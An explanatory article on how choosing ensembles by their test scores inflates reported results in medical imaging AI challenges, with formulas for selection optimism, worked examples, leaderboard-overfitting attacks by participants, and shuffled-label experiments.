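# Choosing ensembles by their test scores in medical AI competitions: how reported results become inflated and how second test sets reveal it

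## Test sets, leaderboards and ensembles in medical AI contests

Medical AI contests, which researchers usually call challenges, compare algorithms by running them on the same patients' data. The organisers set a task, such as finding cancer on mammograms or outlining the liver on a CT scan. They publish example cases with the correct answers, then rank the entrants on further cases whose answers they keep secret. The results can matter beyond the contest. For example, MammoScreen, a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, as Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*.

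Many of the best entries are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, for example by averaging them. If a team chooses the models and their weights using scores on the test patients, then reports the ensemble's score on those same patients, the reported score is on average too high. The expected excess over true performance is called selection optimism. A second test on new patients can reveal it, but the score can also fall by chance or because of distribution shift, meaning a difference in the patients, equipment or labels.

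### From training data to final ranking

The 2019 CHAOS challenge, on outlining abdominal organs, followed a common sequence. In *CHAOS challenge*, Kavur, Gezer and colleagues (2020) report that they gathered scans of 80 patients from one hospital in Izmir, Turkey, 40 with CT and 40 with MRI, and split each group into 20 patients for training and 20 for testing. Three radiologists outlined the organs by hand, and a majority vote decided the final outlines. Teams received the training scans with outlines about three months before a conference session, and the test scans without outlines 24 hours before it. They submitted their own outlines, which the organisers scored before announcing the winners. Afterwards the organisers opened an online system that accepted unlimited submissions, scored them automatically and posted every result immediately. The contest collected more than 550 submissions.

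In some contests, such as CHAOS, teams download the test images and submit their predictions (result submission). In others, they submit a program, which the organisers run on images the teams never receive (code submission). Reinke and colleagues reviewed 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023, with 458 tasks in total. Result submission accounted for more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021, but by 2023 three quarters of tasks required an algorithm or code. The median task had 288 training cases, 80 validation cases and 102 test cases for ranking teams. The median number of teams was 12, though on Kaggle, a general platform for data-science contests, it was 1,347.

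Some contests add a trial run. In ISLES'22, a contest on outlining stroke damage in brain scans, 20 teams tried their software on the organisers' server in a "sanity-check" phase, and 15 entered the final test. Most contests have no further evaluation on external data, but *A Robust Ensemble Algorithm for Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2024) reports that, after ISLES'22, the researchers evaluated algorithms on an external dataset meant to resemble real-world use.

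### What each dataset is for

A team can use the training set however it likes, but it cannot cite its score on that set as evidence of performance, because a model can memorise the patients in it.

The validation set, which some contests call a tuning set, has known answers and is used for making choices. Teams can compare models on it, fit ensemble weights and set a decision threshold as often as they want, but the winning choice's score on that set is then no longer a fair estimate of its performance. Teams often make their own validation data by k-fold cross-validation. They cut the training set into, say, five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and rotate until every patient has a prediction from a model that never trained on that patient. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023), a paper on automated ensemble building, describes fitting ensembles on these "out-of-fold" predictions or on a single held-out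 portion.

Kaggle-style contests split the test patients into two groups. The public leaderboard shows scores on the first group while the contest is running. A team can safely use these scores to check that a submission runs and that nothing has gone badly wrong. But a team that keeps a change because the public score went up is using those patients as validation data. Scores on the second group, the private test set, stay hidden until the contest ends. They are fair for any entry that was final before they came out, but not for an ensemble assembled later from the entries with the best private scores.

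An external test set comes from hospitals, countries or studies that supplied none of the training data. Researchers use it to check whether an algorithm still works elsewhere, but choosing among ensembles by their external scores inflates the winner's score, just as choosing by contest scores does. A contest's own test set often cannot provide this check. Reinke and colleagues found that the median task drew its data from a single centre, and the CHAOS organisers deliberately matched training and test patients on features such as age and image resolution. A fall from a contest score to an external score may therefore reflect both selection optimism and distribution shift.

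### AUC and Dice

AUC, one of two measures that recur in these contests, applies when a model gives each patient a number expressing how likely the condition is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. This equals the share of all such pairs that the model orders correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC needs no decision threshold because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

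The Dice score applies to outlines. If S is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the algorithm marks and G the set that the experts marked, then

Dice = 2 |S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|),

where the bars count voxels. Suppose the true organ fills 100 voxels and the algorithm marks 80, of which 72 are right. Dice is then 2 × 72 / 180 = 0.8. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0. Most networks produce a probability for each voxel, so somebody must pick a cut-off before computing Dice. The ten CHAOS teams whose methods Kavur and colleagues tabulate all cut at 0.5.

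### Five ways to combine three models

In an invented example, three models each give five patients a probability of having a condition. Two of the patients have it and three do not, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs to order, each with one patient who has the condition and one who does not.

| Patient | Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean of A, B, C | Mean of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
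| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | no | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| **AUC** | | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

*Simple averaging* weights every model equally. The average of all three models ranks five of the six pairs correctly, no better than model A alone, because A and C both score patient 3 too high.

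*Weighted averaging* can give the models different weights. With weights of 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C, the five patients' scores are 0.70, 0.53, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, and the AUC is 1.

*Majority voting* first turns each output into a yes or a no. At a cut-off of 0.5, A and C outvote B on patients 2 and 3, so the ensemble misses a real case and raises a false alarm. For outlines, the models can vote on each voxel separately.

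*Stacking* trains a second model on the outputs of other models. A logistic regression, for instance, would take the three columns as inputs and the true condition as its target, and could well give model C a negative weight. *How we won BraTS 2023 Adult Glioma challenge?* (2024) describes 45 trained networks for outlining brain tumours, one for each combination of three architectures, three kinds of data augmentation and five cross-validation folds. It reports four ways of combining their outputs: plain averaging, a label-fusion algorithm called STAPLE, a neural network that drew the final outline from the other networks' probability maps, and a simpler combiner that learned how much weight to give each network in each tumour region. The last two are forms of stacking.

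*Greedy ensemble selection* builds the ensemble one model at a time. Caruana and colleagues (2004) introduced it in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* for libraries of thousands of models, and designed it to optimise any measure the user chooses, including AUC. On the invented patients, the procedure starts with A, the best single model, and then tries averaging A with each model in turn. Adding C or another copy of A leaves the AUC at 0.83, while adding B raises it to 1, so the procedure adds B. No third addition can improve on that, so the procedure can stop with A and B weighted one half each.

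In general, at step n the procedure adds the model j that minimises the error of

(ŷ₁ + … + ŷₙ₋₁ + ŷⱼ) / n,

where ŷ₁ to ŷₙ₋₁ are the predictions of the models already chosen. It may pick the same model several times, and a model's weight is the number of times it was picked divided by the number of picks. The search is also very cheap. As *TabRepo* (2023) points out, it involves no retraining, only averaging stored predictions and computing the error again. A run of 50 rounds over 20 models compares 1,000 candidate ensembles.

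The fitting method affects how closely an ensemble follows the quirks of the patients used to fit it. Purucker and Beel (2023), in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, compared greedy selection with a numerical optimiser that could assign any weight, positive or negative. They fitted both methods on validation data from 71 general-purpose classification datasets, then ranked them and the best single model on the validation data and on separate test data. For AUC on two-class problems, the optimiser's mean rank was 1.02 on the validation data, almost always first, but 1.83 on the test data, where greedy selection overtook it. For balanced accuracy, which scores yes-or-no decisions, the optimiser kept its lead. Normalising its weights to imitate greedy selection removed the problem for AUC. Greedy selection therefore owes some of its robustness to its coarse weights, many of them zero.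 But it still chooses by score, so its score on the patients used for choosing is still too high on average.

### Where test information gets in

Suppose the five patients in the table are a contest's test set. Leaving out model C because the AUC rises without it uses test information, as does settling on weights of 2/3 and 1/3 or choosing the decision threshold that makes the fewest errors on these patients. With those weights, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all five patients correctly and a threshold of 0.6 misses patient 2, but a sixth patient might easily reverse that preference.

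The remaining choice is which finished ensemble to report, and it is easy to overlook because nobody adjusts anything inside a model. In the CHAOS task of outlining the liver on CT, one team, MedianCHAOS, has six entries in the results, with mean scores from 59.05 to 80.45 on a 100-point scale that combines Dice with three other measures. The two best, both averages of five networks, scored 80.45 and 80.43, and the higher one won the conference session. Each entry's scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the 20 patients, so a gap of 0.02 gives no reason to think one ensemble is better than the other. Reporting the top score among several entries is still selection, even where the rules allow it. The size of the resulting bias depends on the number of candidates and how similar they are.

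An organiser, or any researcher once the organisers release the test labels, can make these choices by computer and search thousands of combinations in minutes. A participant usually sees only a score for each submission, which slows selection but doesn't prevent it. There are seven ways to average one or more of the models A, B and C with equal weights, so a participant could find that A with B scores best by making seven submissions.

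Kavur and colleagues call this "peeking", and looked for it among the online submissions to CHAOS. They treated resubmissions at short intervals and changes confined to a few particular patients as warning signs, then asked the teams for an explanation. The six teams they list made between 13 and 21 submissions each, and their scores rose by between 10% and 30%. These increases don't measure selection optimism, because some of the gain may have been real improvement and the organisers had no second test set or statistical test for peeking.

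### How common ensembles are, and how teams validate them

The broadest count comes from *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues 2023), which covers all 80 competitions held in 2021 at ISBI and MICCAI, two conferences on medical imaging. A companion paper, *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues 2022), gives the participants' detailed answers. The analysis used 249 responses, all from the MICCAI contests, and teams answered before they knew their final rank.

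Half of the respondents submitted a single model. Another 27% combined copies of one model trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the training data, and 17% combined different models. In total, 44% used ensembles, although the companion paper's abstract reports 50%. The median ensemble had five members and the largest had 21.

Winners in the survey used ensembles of one model trained with different random seeds 5.6 times as often as other participants, ensembles of models trained on different data splits 1.7 times as often, and ensembles of different models 2.5 times as often. But the sample included only 22 winners, and ensembling was not among the eight features that differed between winners and other participants at the 5% significance level. None of those eight differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The survey is consistent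 with the common belief that ensembles win contests but does not establish it.

Reports on later contests show a similar pattern, though they describe leading entries rather than all entries. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) reviews winning solutions from three contests that the Radiological Society of North America ran on Kaggle from 2022 to 2024, and lists multi-model ensembling among their shared features. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) calls ensembling a key strategy for many of the top teams in the CMRxMotion contest on heart scans. The winners combined several networks' predictions for each image slice, then used a voting scheme to merge the slice results into one.

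Validation was less thorough than the modelling. In the 2021 survey, 52% of respondents checked their work on a single split of the training data, 37% used k-fold cross-validation, and 6% did no internal evaluation. A single split of a few hundred patients leaves a small validation set, which makes it tempting to use the leaderboard score as a second check. Organisers reported cheating in 4% of cases, where competitors submitted too many similar methods from different user accounts or tried to extract the test set from the submission platform.

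## Why choosing an ensemble by its test score inflates the score

The highest of several test scores is usually partly due to luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that predict coin tosses. One program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. That program would still get only about half of the next 20 tosses right, though anyone who saw only its first score might think it could predict coin tosses.

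The same argument covers real models. Suppose each candidate's test score is unbiased: over many possible groups of test patients, it would average out to the candidate's true performance. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the one with the highest true performance the best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, and its true performance is no higher than the best candidate's. It follows that

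winner's score − winner's true performance ≥ best candidate's score − best candidate's true performance.

The right-hand side averages zero because the scores don't affect which candidate is truly best. The left-hand side, the winner's excess, must therefore average zero or more. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof. The proof needs no assumption about how the scores vary or how much the candidates differ, but it doesn't give the size of the excess.

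### The best of K equal candidates

To get a size, suppose that K candidate ensembles all have the same true performance and that their test scores differ only by chance. The standard error, SE, measures how far a score typically strays from true performance because of which patients happened to be in the test set. For an accuracy of p on n patients,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score averaged over patients, such as mean Dice, it is the standard deviation across patients divided by √n.

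If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each one equals the true performance plus SE times a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score belongs to the candidate with the largest draw. Its expected excess is therefore SE × c(K), where c(K) is the expected value of the largest of K such draws:

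c(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula adds up the ways one draw can land at x while the other K − 1 land below it. The factor K appears because any of the K draws could be the largest.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) explains that, by symmetry, the expected value of the largest draw is half that distance, so c(10) is about 1.54 and c(100) is about 2.51. Growth is slow from there, and c(1,000) is only about 3.24.

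If 100 ensembles are all truly 80% accurate and each is tested on 200 patients, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is expected to be 2.51 standard errors too high, which is about 7 points here. The best ensemble would therefore score 87% on average, but only 80% on average when tested on a new group of patients.

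### Similar models and larger test sets

Seven points is too pessimistic for most contests, because the candidates' scores are not independent. All of them face the same patients, and a blurred scan or an unusual tumour tends to defeat many models at once. If every pair of scores has correlation r, each score can be split into a shared part and a part of its own:

score of candidate j = true performance + SE × (√r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zⱼ),

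where Z₀ and all the Zⱼ are independent standard normal draws. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses the same split to correct for multiple statistical tests. The shared part, Z₀, raises or lowers every candidate equally. It has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the candidates' own parts contribute to the bias, so

expected excess = SE × √(1 − r) × c(K).

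*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to derive results for equally correlated draws from results for independent draws.

With r = 0.9, the square root is 0.316, so the excess for 100 candidates and 200 patients drops from 7.1 points to 2.2. Testing on more patients also reduces the excess. With 5,000 patients, 25 times as many, the standard error is a fifth as large, and the excess is 1.4 points for independent scores and 0.45 points at r = 0.9. The table uses the formula to give the excess in other cases, in percentage points, when every candidate's true accuracy is 80%.

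| Test patients | Candidates | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Models whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.9 are very similar. If two models each have accuracy p and their mistakes have correlation r, they are both right or both wrong on a share p² + (1 − p)² + 2rp(1 − p) of patients. At 80% accuracy, that is 68% of patients if their mistakes are independent and 97% if r = 0.9. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this agreement for 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found an average of 85%, compared with 62% for independent mistakes. This corresponds to an r of roughly 0.6 at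 the models' average accuracy of 75.6%.

Ensembles drawn from one pool of models tend to make similar errors. Suppose the errors in individual models' outputs correlate at 0.6, and two ensembles of five models share four members. The errors in their averaged outputs then correlate at 0.98. The correlation between their accuracies would be somewhat lower, since small differences in output can still move a patient's result across the decision threshold. This similarity is the main limit on score inflation when a team compares many variants of one ensemble, though such a team can also compare a great many variants, which increases the inflation.

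Picking a contest's winner by test score creates the same bias, even if no team chooses among its own entries. Reinke and colleagues found a median contest size of 102 test cases and 12 teams. In a contest of that size, if every team were truly 80% accurate and r were 0.6, the winning score would be about 4 percentage points too high on average.

Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations closely match the formula. With 1,000 independent classifiers, each truly 90% accurate, and 3,000 test cases, the best score averaged 91.73%, an excess of 1.73 points, compared with 1.78 from the formula. When they made each pair of classifiers correlate at 0.36, the excess fell to 1.40 points, compared with 1.42 from the formula. The formula slightly overestimates the excess because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which makes high scores slightly rarer than a normal distribution implies.

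For rare conditions, the total number of patients can make a test score seem more reliable than it is. Møllersen and Holsbø also simulated 1,000 independent classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90 on 3,000 cases, of which only 51 had the condition. The best AUC averaged 0.956, which is 5.6 points too high on a 100-point scale. This was more than three times the excess for accuracy with the same number of cases. AUC compares patients who have the condition with patients who don't, so the estimate is uncertain when either group is small, even if the total is large.

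Møllersen and Holsbø modelled that simulation on the SIIM-ISIC melanoma contest on Kaggle, where fewer than 2% of the skin images showed melanomas. An ensemble won with an AUC of 0.949. To estimate how much of this was luck, they pulled all the teams' scores towards a common value until simulated contests produced a winning score of 0.949 on average. The best true AUC in that version was 0.899, and almost two thirds of the teams had scored above it. This estimate is rough. It assumes that the teams' scores are independent, which exaggerates the luck, but in simulations where the right answer was known, the method removed only a quarter to just over half of the excess. For a Kaggle contest on obesity risk with 13,840 synthetic test cases, the same method lowered the best accuracy only from 91.2% to 90.5%.

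### Fitted ensemble weights

Inflation from fitting ensemble weights to the test labels needs a separate calculation, because the weights can take any value and there is no list of K candidates to count.

Suppose a team combines the outputs of M models and chooses the weights by least squares: it finds the weights that minimise the mean squared difference between the ensemble's outputs and the true outcomes of n patients. Each outcome consists of a part that depends on the patient's data and some noise with variance s². Least squares cannot separate the two, so the weights partly follow the noise. With M free weights, the fitted outputs absorb on average a share M/n of the noise variance. This gives

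expected error on the outcomes used for fitting = B + s²(1 − M/n),

expected error on fresh outcomes = B + s²(1 + M/n).

B is the error that would remain with the best possible weights and no noise. "Fresh outcomes" means the same patients with the noise drawn again. In the first line, the absorbed noise no longer counts as error because the ensemble reproduces it. In the second, the ensemble still contains the old noise, which has nothing to do with the new noise and simply adds to the error. The gap between the two lines is

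2Ms²/n.

For 10 weights and 200 patients, the gap is 2 × 10/200 = 0.1, or 10% of the noise variance. Leaving B aside, the team would report an error of 0.95s² and get 1.05s² on fresh outcomes. With 5,000 patients, the gap falls to 0.4% of the noise variance.

Half of this gap is a real loss of accuracy, because weights fitted to 200 patients predict worse than the ideal weights would, by 0.05s² in this example. The other half comes from the ensemble fitting noise in the same data used to score it. The gap is slightly larger for new patients, because the models' outputs also differ for them. AUC and Dice have no formula this simple, but weights that maximise them on the test patients also fit the peculiarities of those patients.

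Constraints on the weights help because they limit how closely the ensemble can fit the noise. The gap equals 2/n times the sum, over patients, of the covariance between a patient's outcome and the ensemble's prediction for that patient, so anything that makes the predictions less sensitive to individual outcomes reduces it. If the 10 weights must add up to 1, only nine are free, and the gap falls from 10% to 9% of the noise variance. Forbidding negative weights usually reduces the gap more. It prevents the ensemble from fitting small differences between two similar models on these particular patients by giving one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. It also sets many weights to exactly zero. With normally distributed noise, the average number of non-zero weights then replaces M, so if four of the 10 models typically remain, the gap is 4%. This is consistent with Purucker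 and Beel's finding that normalised weights no longer overfitted AUC.

Equal weighting removes the term only if the team fixed the members beforehand, because otherwise the predictions still depend on the outcomes. A team that picks the best five of 20 models and averages them equally fits no weights but still chooses from 15,504 possible ensembles, for which c(K) is just under 4. If all 20 models are equivalent, every such ensemble is 80% accurate, and every pair of ensemble scores correlates at 0.9 or more, the excess on 200 patients could be as much as 3.5 points.

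### Building an ensemble from leaderboard scores

In a contest, teams usually see a score before deciding what to submit next, which statisticians call adaptive selection. This can produce a much larger bias than choosing among candidates that were fixed before anyone saw a score, and ensembles are a particularly effective way to produce it.

In 2015 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt demonstrated this with the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest on predicting how long patients would spend in hospital. In the simplest version of the method, a participant who knows nothing about the patients has to predict yes or no for each one. The participant submits random answers many times, keeps each submission that gets more than half the answers right, and combines those by majority vote. Submissions that get less than half right can also be used, because reversing all their answers puts them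 above half.

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 1,000 patients and the participant makes 200 random submissions, reversing those that score below half. The expected result takes three steps to work out:

1. A random submission gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼) = 15.8. The average distance from 500, in either direction, is 15.8 × √(2/π) = 12.6 answers. After the reversals, each submission is therefore right on about 512.6 of the 1,000 patients, or 51.26%.
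2. For any one patient, each of the 200 votes is then correct with probability 0.5126. The expected number of correct votes is 102.5, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼) = 7.07.
3. The vote is correct if more than 100 of the votes are correct. The expected number is 2.52 votes above that line, which is 2.52/7.07 = 0.357 standard deviations. A normal distribution puts the probability at 0.639.

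The ensemble therefore scores about 64% on the public leaderboard. On new patients it scores 50%, because the public scores contained no information about those patients' outcomes. If the participant instead discarded the submissions that scored below 50%, as Hardt did, about 100 votes would remain and the public score would be about 60%.

With k submissions and n public labels, the same steps give an expected public accuracy of Φ(√(2k/(πn))). The best of the 200 random entries would score only about 54% by itself. Each entry is barely better than chance on the public patients, but the vote adds up 200 slight advantages, just as a genuine ensemble adds up the strengths of its members. Going from 200 to 800 submissions raises the vote's excess over chance from 14 points to 26, but raises the best single entry's excess by only about a sixth.

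Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) describe this difference in general terms in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The largest error in the scores of k models grows at most in proportion to √(log(k)/n) if the models are fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to √(k/n) if they are chosen adaptively. Mania and colleagues compare the strategy behind the faster growth to "selectively ensembling k models".

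In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) prove the √(k/n) result for Hardt's method and test it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, offers little protection, because the method works as long as each score is accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best.

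Entrants in the Heritage contest predicted days in hospital, a number rather than a yes or no, so Hardt started from two different sets of predictions. Each submission randomly took some patients' values from one set and the rest from the other. Hardt kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two sets' scores, then used their votes to choose between the two sets for each patient. From a simulation, Hardt estimated that 700 submissions could have moved an entrant from around 150th place on the public leaderboard into the top ten, without any improvement in real predictive ability. *The Leaderboard Problem*, Hardt's published code for the simulation, explains that the true outcomes were not available, so Hardt generated artificial ones to match the published scores of two simple benchmarks. The starting predictions were noisy copies of those artificial outcomes. The method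 would not have won the prize, which depended on the private test set.

Few participants would submit random answers, but the method also works on top of a good model. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of hard-to-classify cases. Suppose a model is right about 700 of 1,000 patients and can only guess about the other 300, so its true accuracy is 85%. A participant who knows which patients are uncertain can try 200 random sets of answers for only those 300. The formula gives 74% accuracy on them, which raises the public score to 92%.

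A team that averages the models with the best leaderboard scores follows a milder version of the same procedure. The bias is smaller because the models contain real information and resemble one another. Greedy ensemble selection on test labels is also adaptive, because each addition depends on how the current ensemble scored. Its bias can therefore exceed what the best-of-K formula gives for the number of ensembles compared.

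Test scores are also harder to inflate when there are more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to create a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, their best attack used 5,000 submissions and inflated accuracy by only about 3 points. Scores are easier to inflate for a yes-or-no diagnosis, which has only two classes, and medical test sets are usually much smaller than ImageNet's.

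Ordinary participants may still overfit far less than in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting to public leaderboards in more than 100 Kaggle contests.

### Unequal candidates, chance and distribution shift

The best-of-K calculations assumed equally good candidates, but real candidates differ, so choosing by score can find a better one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated what happens with three candidates whose scores are independent. If all three are equally good, the winner's expected excess is 0.85 standard errors. If their true values are one standard error apart, the best candidate gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the expected excess is 0.54 standard errors. At two standard errors apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original 2006 paper gave much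 smaller excesses for unequal candidates, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of an error in the simulation.

On 200 patients, ensembles spaced one standard error apart have true accuracies of about 77%, 80% and 83%. Choosing by score gives an average true accuracy of 81.9%, almost 2 points better than picking an ensemble at random. But the average reported score is 83.5%, still 1.5 points too high. Choosing by score is sensible, but the team needs to test the chosen ensemble on other patients to find out how good it is.

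Møllersen and Holsbø found the same pattern with 1,000 classifiers. They measured how far the winning score exceeded the best classifier's true accuracy. Spreading the classifiers' true accuracies evenly over a range of 2.5 points reduced this excess from 1.7 points to 1.3, and adding correlation reduced it to 1.0. The winner is often slightly worse than the best classifier, so the excess over its own true accuracy is larger.

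These results are averages, and a single retest can easily fail to show them. In the earlier case of 100 equal candidates, 200 patients and r = 0.9, the expected excess is 2.2 points. If the winner is retested on 200 new patients from the same population, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the second score would be higher than the first in more than a quarter of such retests. The scores of an ensemble not selected by score would vary by about as much, so a fall of 3 or 4 points on one new test set of this size is weak evidence of selection optimism. High correlation doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a group of unusually easy patients raises all the candidates' scores together.

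The formulas also assume that the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. Distribution shift can lower the score further, or raise it if the new patients are easier to diagnose, and we can't predict the size of this effect from SE, r or K. Researchers can separate it from the effect of selection by testing an ensemble fixed in advance on the same two datasets. Selection inflates only the chosen ensemble's first score, while a shift changes the second scores of both ensembles. If the shift affects both equally, how much further the chosen ensemble's score falls is an estimate of how much selection inflated it, again with a margin for chance.

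## Experiments in which the true performance is known

Nobody knows the true performance of a real contest entry, so a contest alone cannot show how much selection inflated a winning score. Researchers can remove the signal by shuffling the patients' labels or generating the data at random, so that every model's true performance is chance. Any better score must then come from luck or from picking a lucky result. With real data, they can keep the models and test images fixed and change only which labels they use to fit the ensemble.

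### The best of 124 classifiers on shuffled labels

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, used data from two cancer studies that had measured the activity of thousands of genes in tissue samples. The colon data had 2,000 genes and 62 samples, 40 of them tumours. The prostate data had 5,908 genes and 102 samples, 52 of them cancers. Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the "cancer" and "normal" labels 20 times in each dataset, balancing each shuffle so that the new labels could not resemble the true ones by accident. They left the gene measurements unchanged, so the classifiers worked on realistic data, in which many genes rise and fall together, but the genes were unrelated to the labels.

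On every shuffled dataset, they ran 124 classifier variants and estimated each one's error rate by five-fold cross-validation. The variants used ten standard methods, including nearest neighbours (which gives a sample the label of the most similar samples), random forests and neural networks. Variants of the same method differed in ordinary settings, such as how many genes to keep and which statistic to choose them by. Few of the 124 were ensembles, but selecting among them by score has the same effect as selecting among ensembles.

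The table gives median error rates over the shuffles. The last row is simple arithmetic from the class sizes.

| | Colon, 62 samples | Prostate, 102 samples |
|---|---|---|
| All variants, median | 43% | 52% |
| Lowest error among 16 variants | 34% | 46% |
| Lowest error among all 124 variants | 31% | 41% |
| Always guessing the commoner class | 35% | 49% |

A researcher who reported only the best variant would typically have claimed 69% accuracy for a colon cancer test based on genes that carried no information about the labels.

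In the colon data, unequal classes explain part of the 12-point drop from 43% to 31%. A useless classifier that always predicts "tumour" is wrong on only 22 of 62 samples, or 35%, while one that guesses in proportion to the classes is wrong on 46%. The variants therefore differed in true error even though none of them had learned anything. The 31% is only about 4 points below the error from always predicting "tumour". The prostate data give a cleaner measurement because the classes are almost equal. Every useless classifier there has a true error close to 50%, so the apparent 41% is about 9 points too low.

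For comparison, the best-of-K formula gives an excess of almost 13 points for 124 independent scores on 102 samples. An excess of 9 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the variants' scores. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes a separate test set, while cross-validation uses the same samples for training and scoring. Ensembles drawn from one pool of models are usually more alike than these variants, so their excess would be smaller.

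Fixing the number of genes and the method of choosing them leaves the 16 variants in the table. These produced 9 of the 12 points on the colon data and 6 of the 11 on the prostate data. The other 108 variants added only 3 and 5 points, which fits the formula's slow growth with the number of candidates. Boulesteix and Strobl attribute more of the bias to the choice among the ten methods than to the settings. Still, sticking to one method gives little protection. Nearest neighbours alone had 45 variants, and picking the best one reduced its error on the shuffled colon labels from 45% to 33%.

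They also ran the 124 variants with the true labels, where the lowest error was 11% for the colon data and about 6% for the prostate data. When they repeated the analysis on random subsamples containing between 60% and 95% of the samples, the lowest error stayed at 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate. With fewer samples, each classifier gets worse, but its error estimate also gets noisier, so the lowest of the 124 estimates falls further below the true error. In these data the two effects roughly cancelled. A study of 37 patients that reports its best classifier can therefore look as good as a study of 59.

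Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the best error rate beside the best error rate on shuffled labels. For the colon data, the report would say that gene measurements reduced the lowest achievable error from 31% to 11%. This comparison accounts for the number of variants tried and for unequal classes, and a contest organiser could apply it to a search over ensembles. It is good evidence that the genes carry some signal, but it doesn't correct the 11%, which is still the lowest of 124 noisy estimates. Adding back the 12 points by which the search lowered the error on shuffled labels would not be right either, because error rates near 11% vary less by chance than error rates near 45%. With real signal, some variants are also truly better than others, which further reduces the bias from picking the lowest error.

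### Tuning by hand

A researcher can produce the same bias without drawing up a list of variants, by repeatedly running a cross-validation, looking at the score and adjusting the method. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, call this "overfitting by observer". They cite a demonstration by Skocik and colleagues, who adjusted a model in this way on randomly generated data and obtained a cross-validation score better than chance. The bias can arise even when each run is technically correct, with no model scored on cases it was trained on, because the researcher uses the scores to decide what to change.

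Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied an automated version. They generated training data with no difference between two classes, tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error, and generated independent test data to measure the true error. They also tested nested cross-validation, which works as follows:

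1. Set aside one part of the data (the outer test part).
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the remaining parts and choose the settings with the lowest error.
3. Train a classifier with those settings on the remaining parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the scores.

The choice in step 2 never uses the cases that supply the score in step 3. Boulesteix and Strobl credit Varma and Simon with showing that this separation deals correctly with the bias from tuning. For an ensemble, step 2 would have to include choosing the members and weights afresh in every round.

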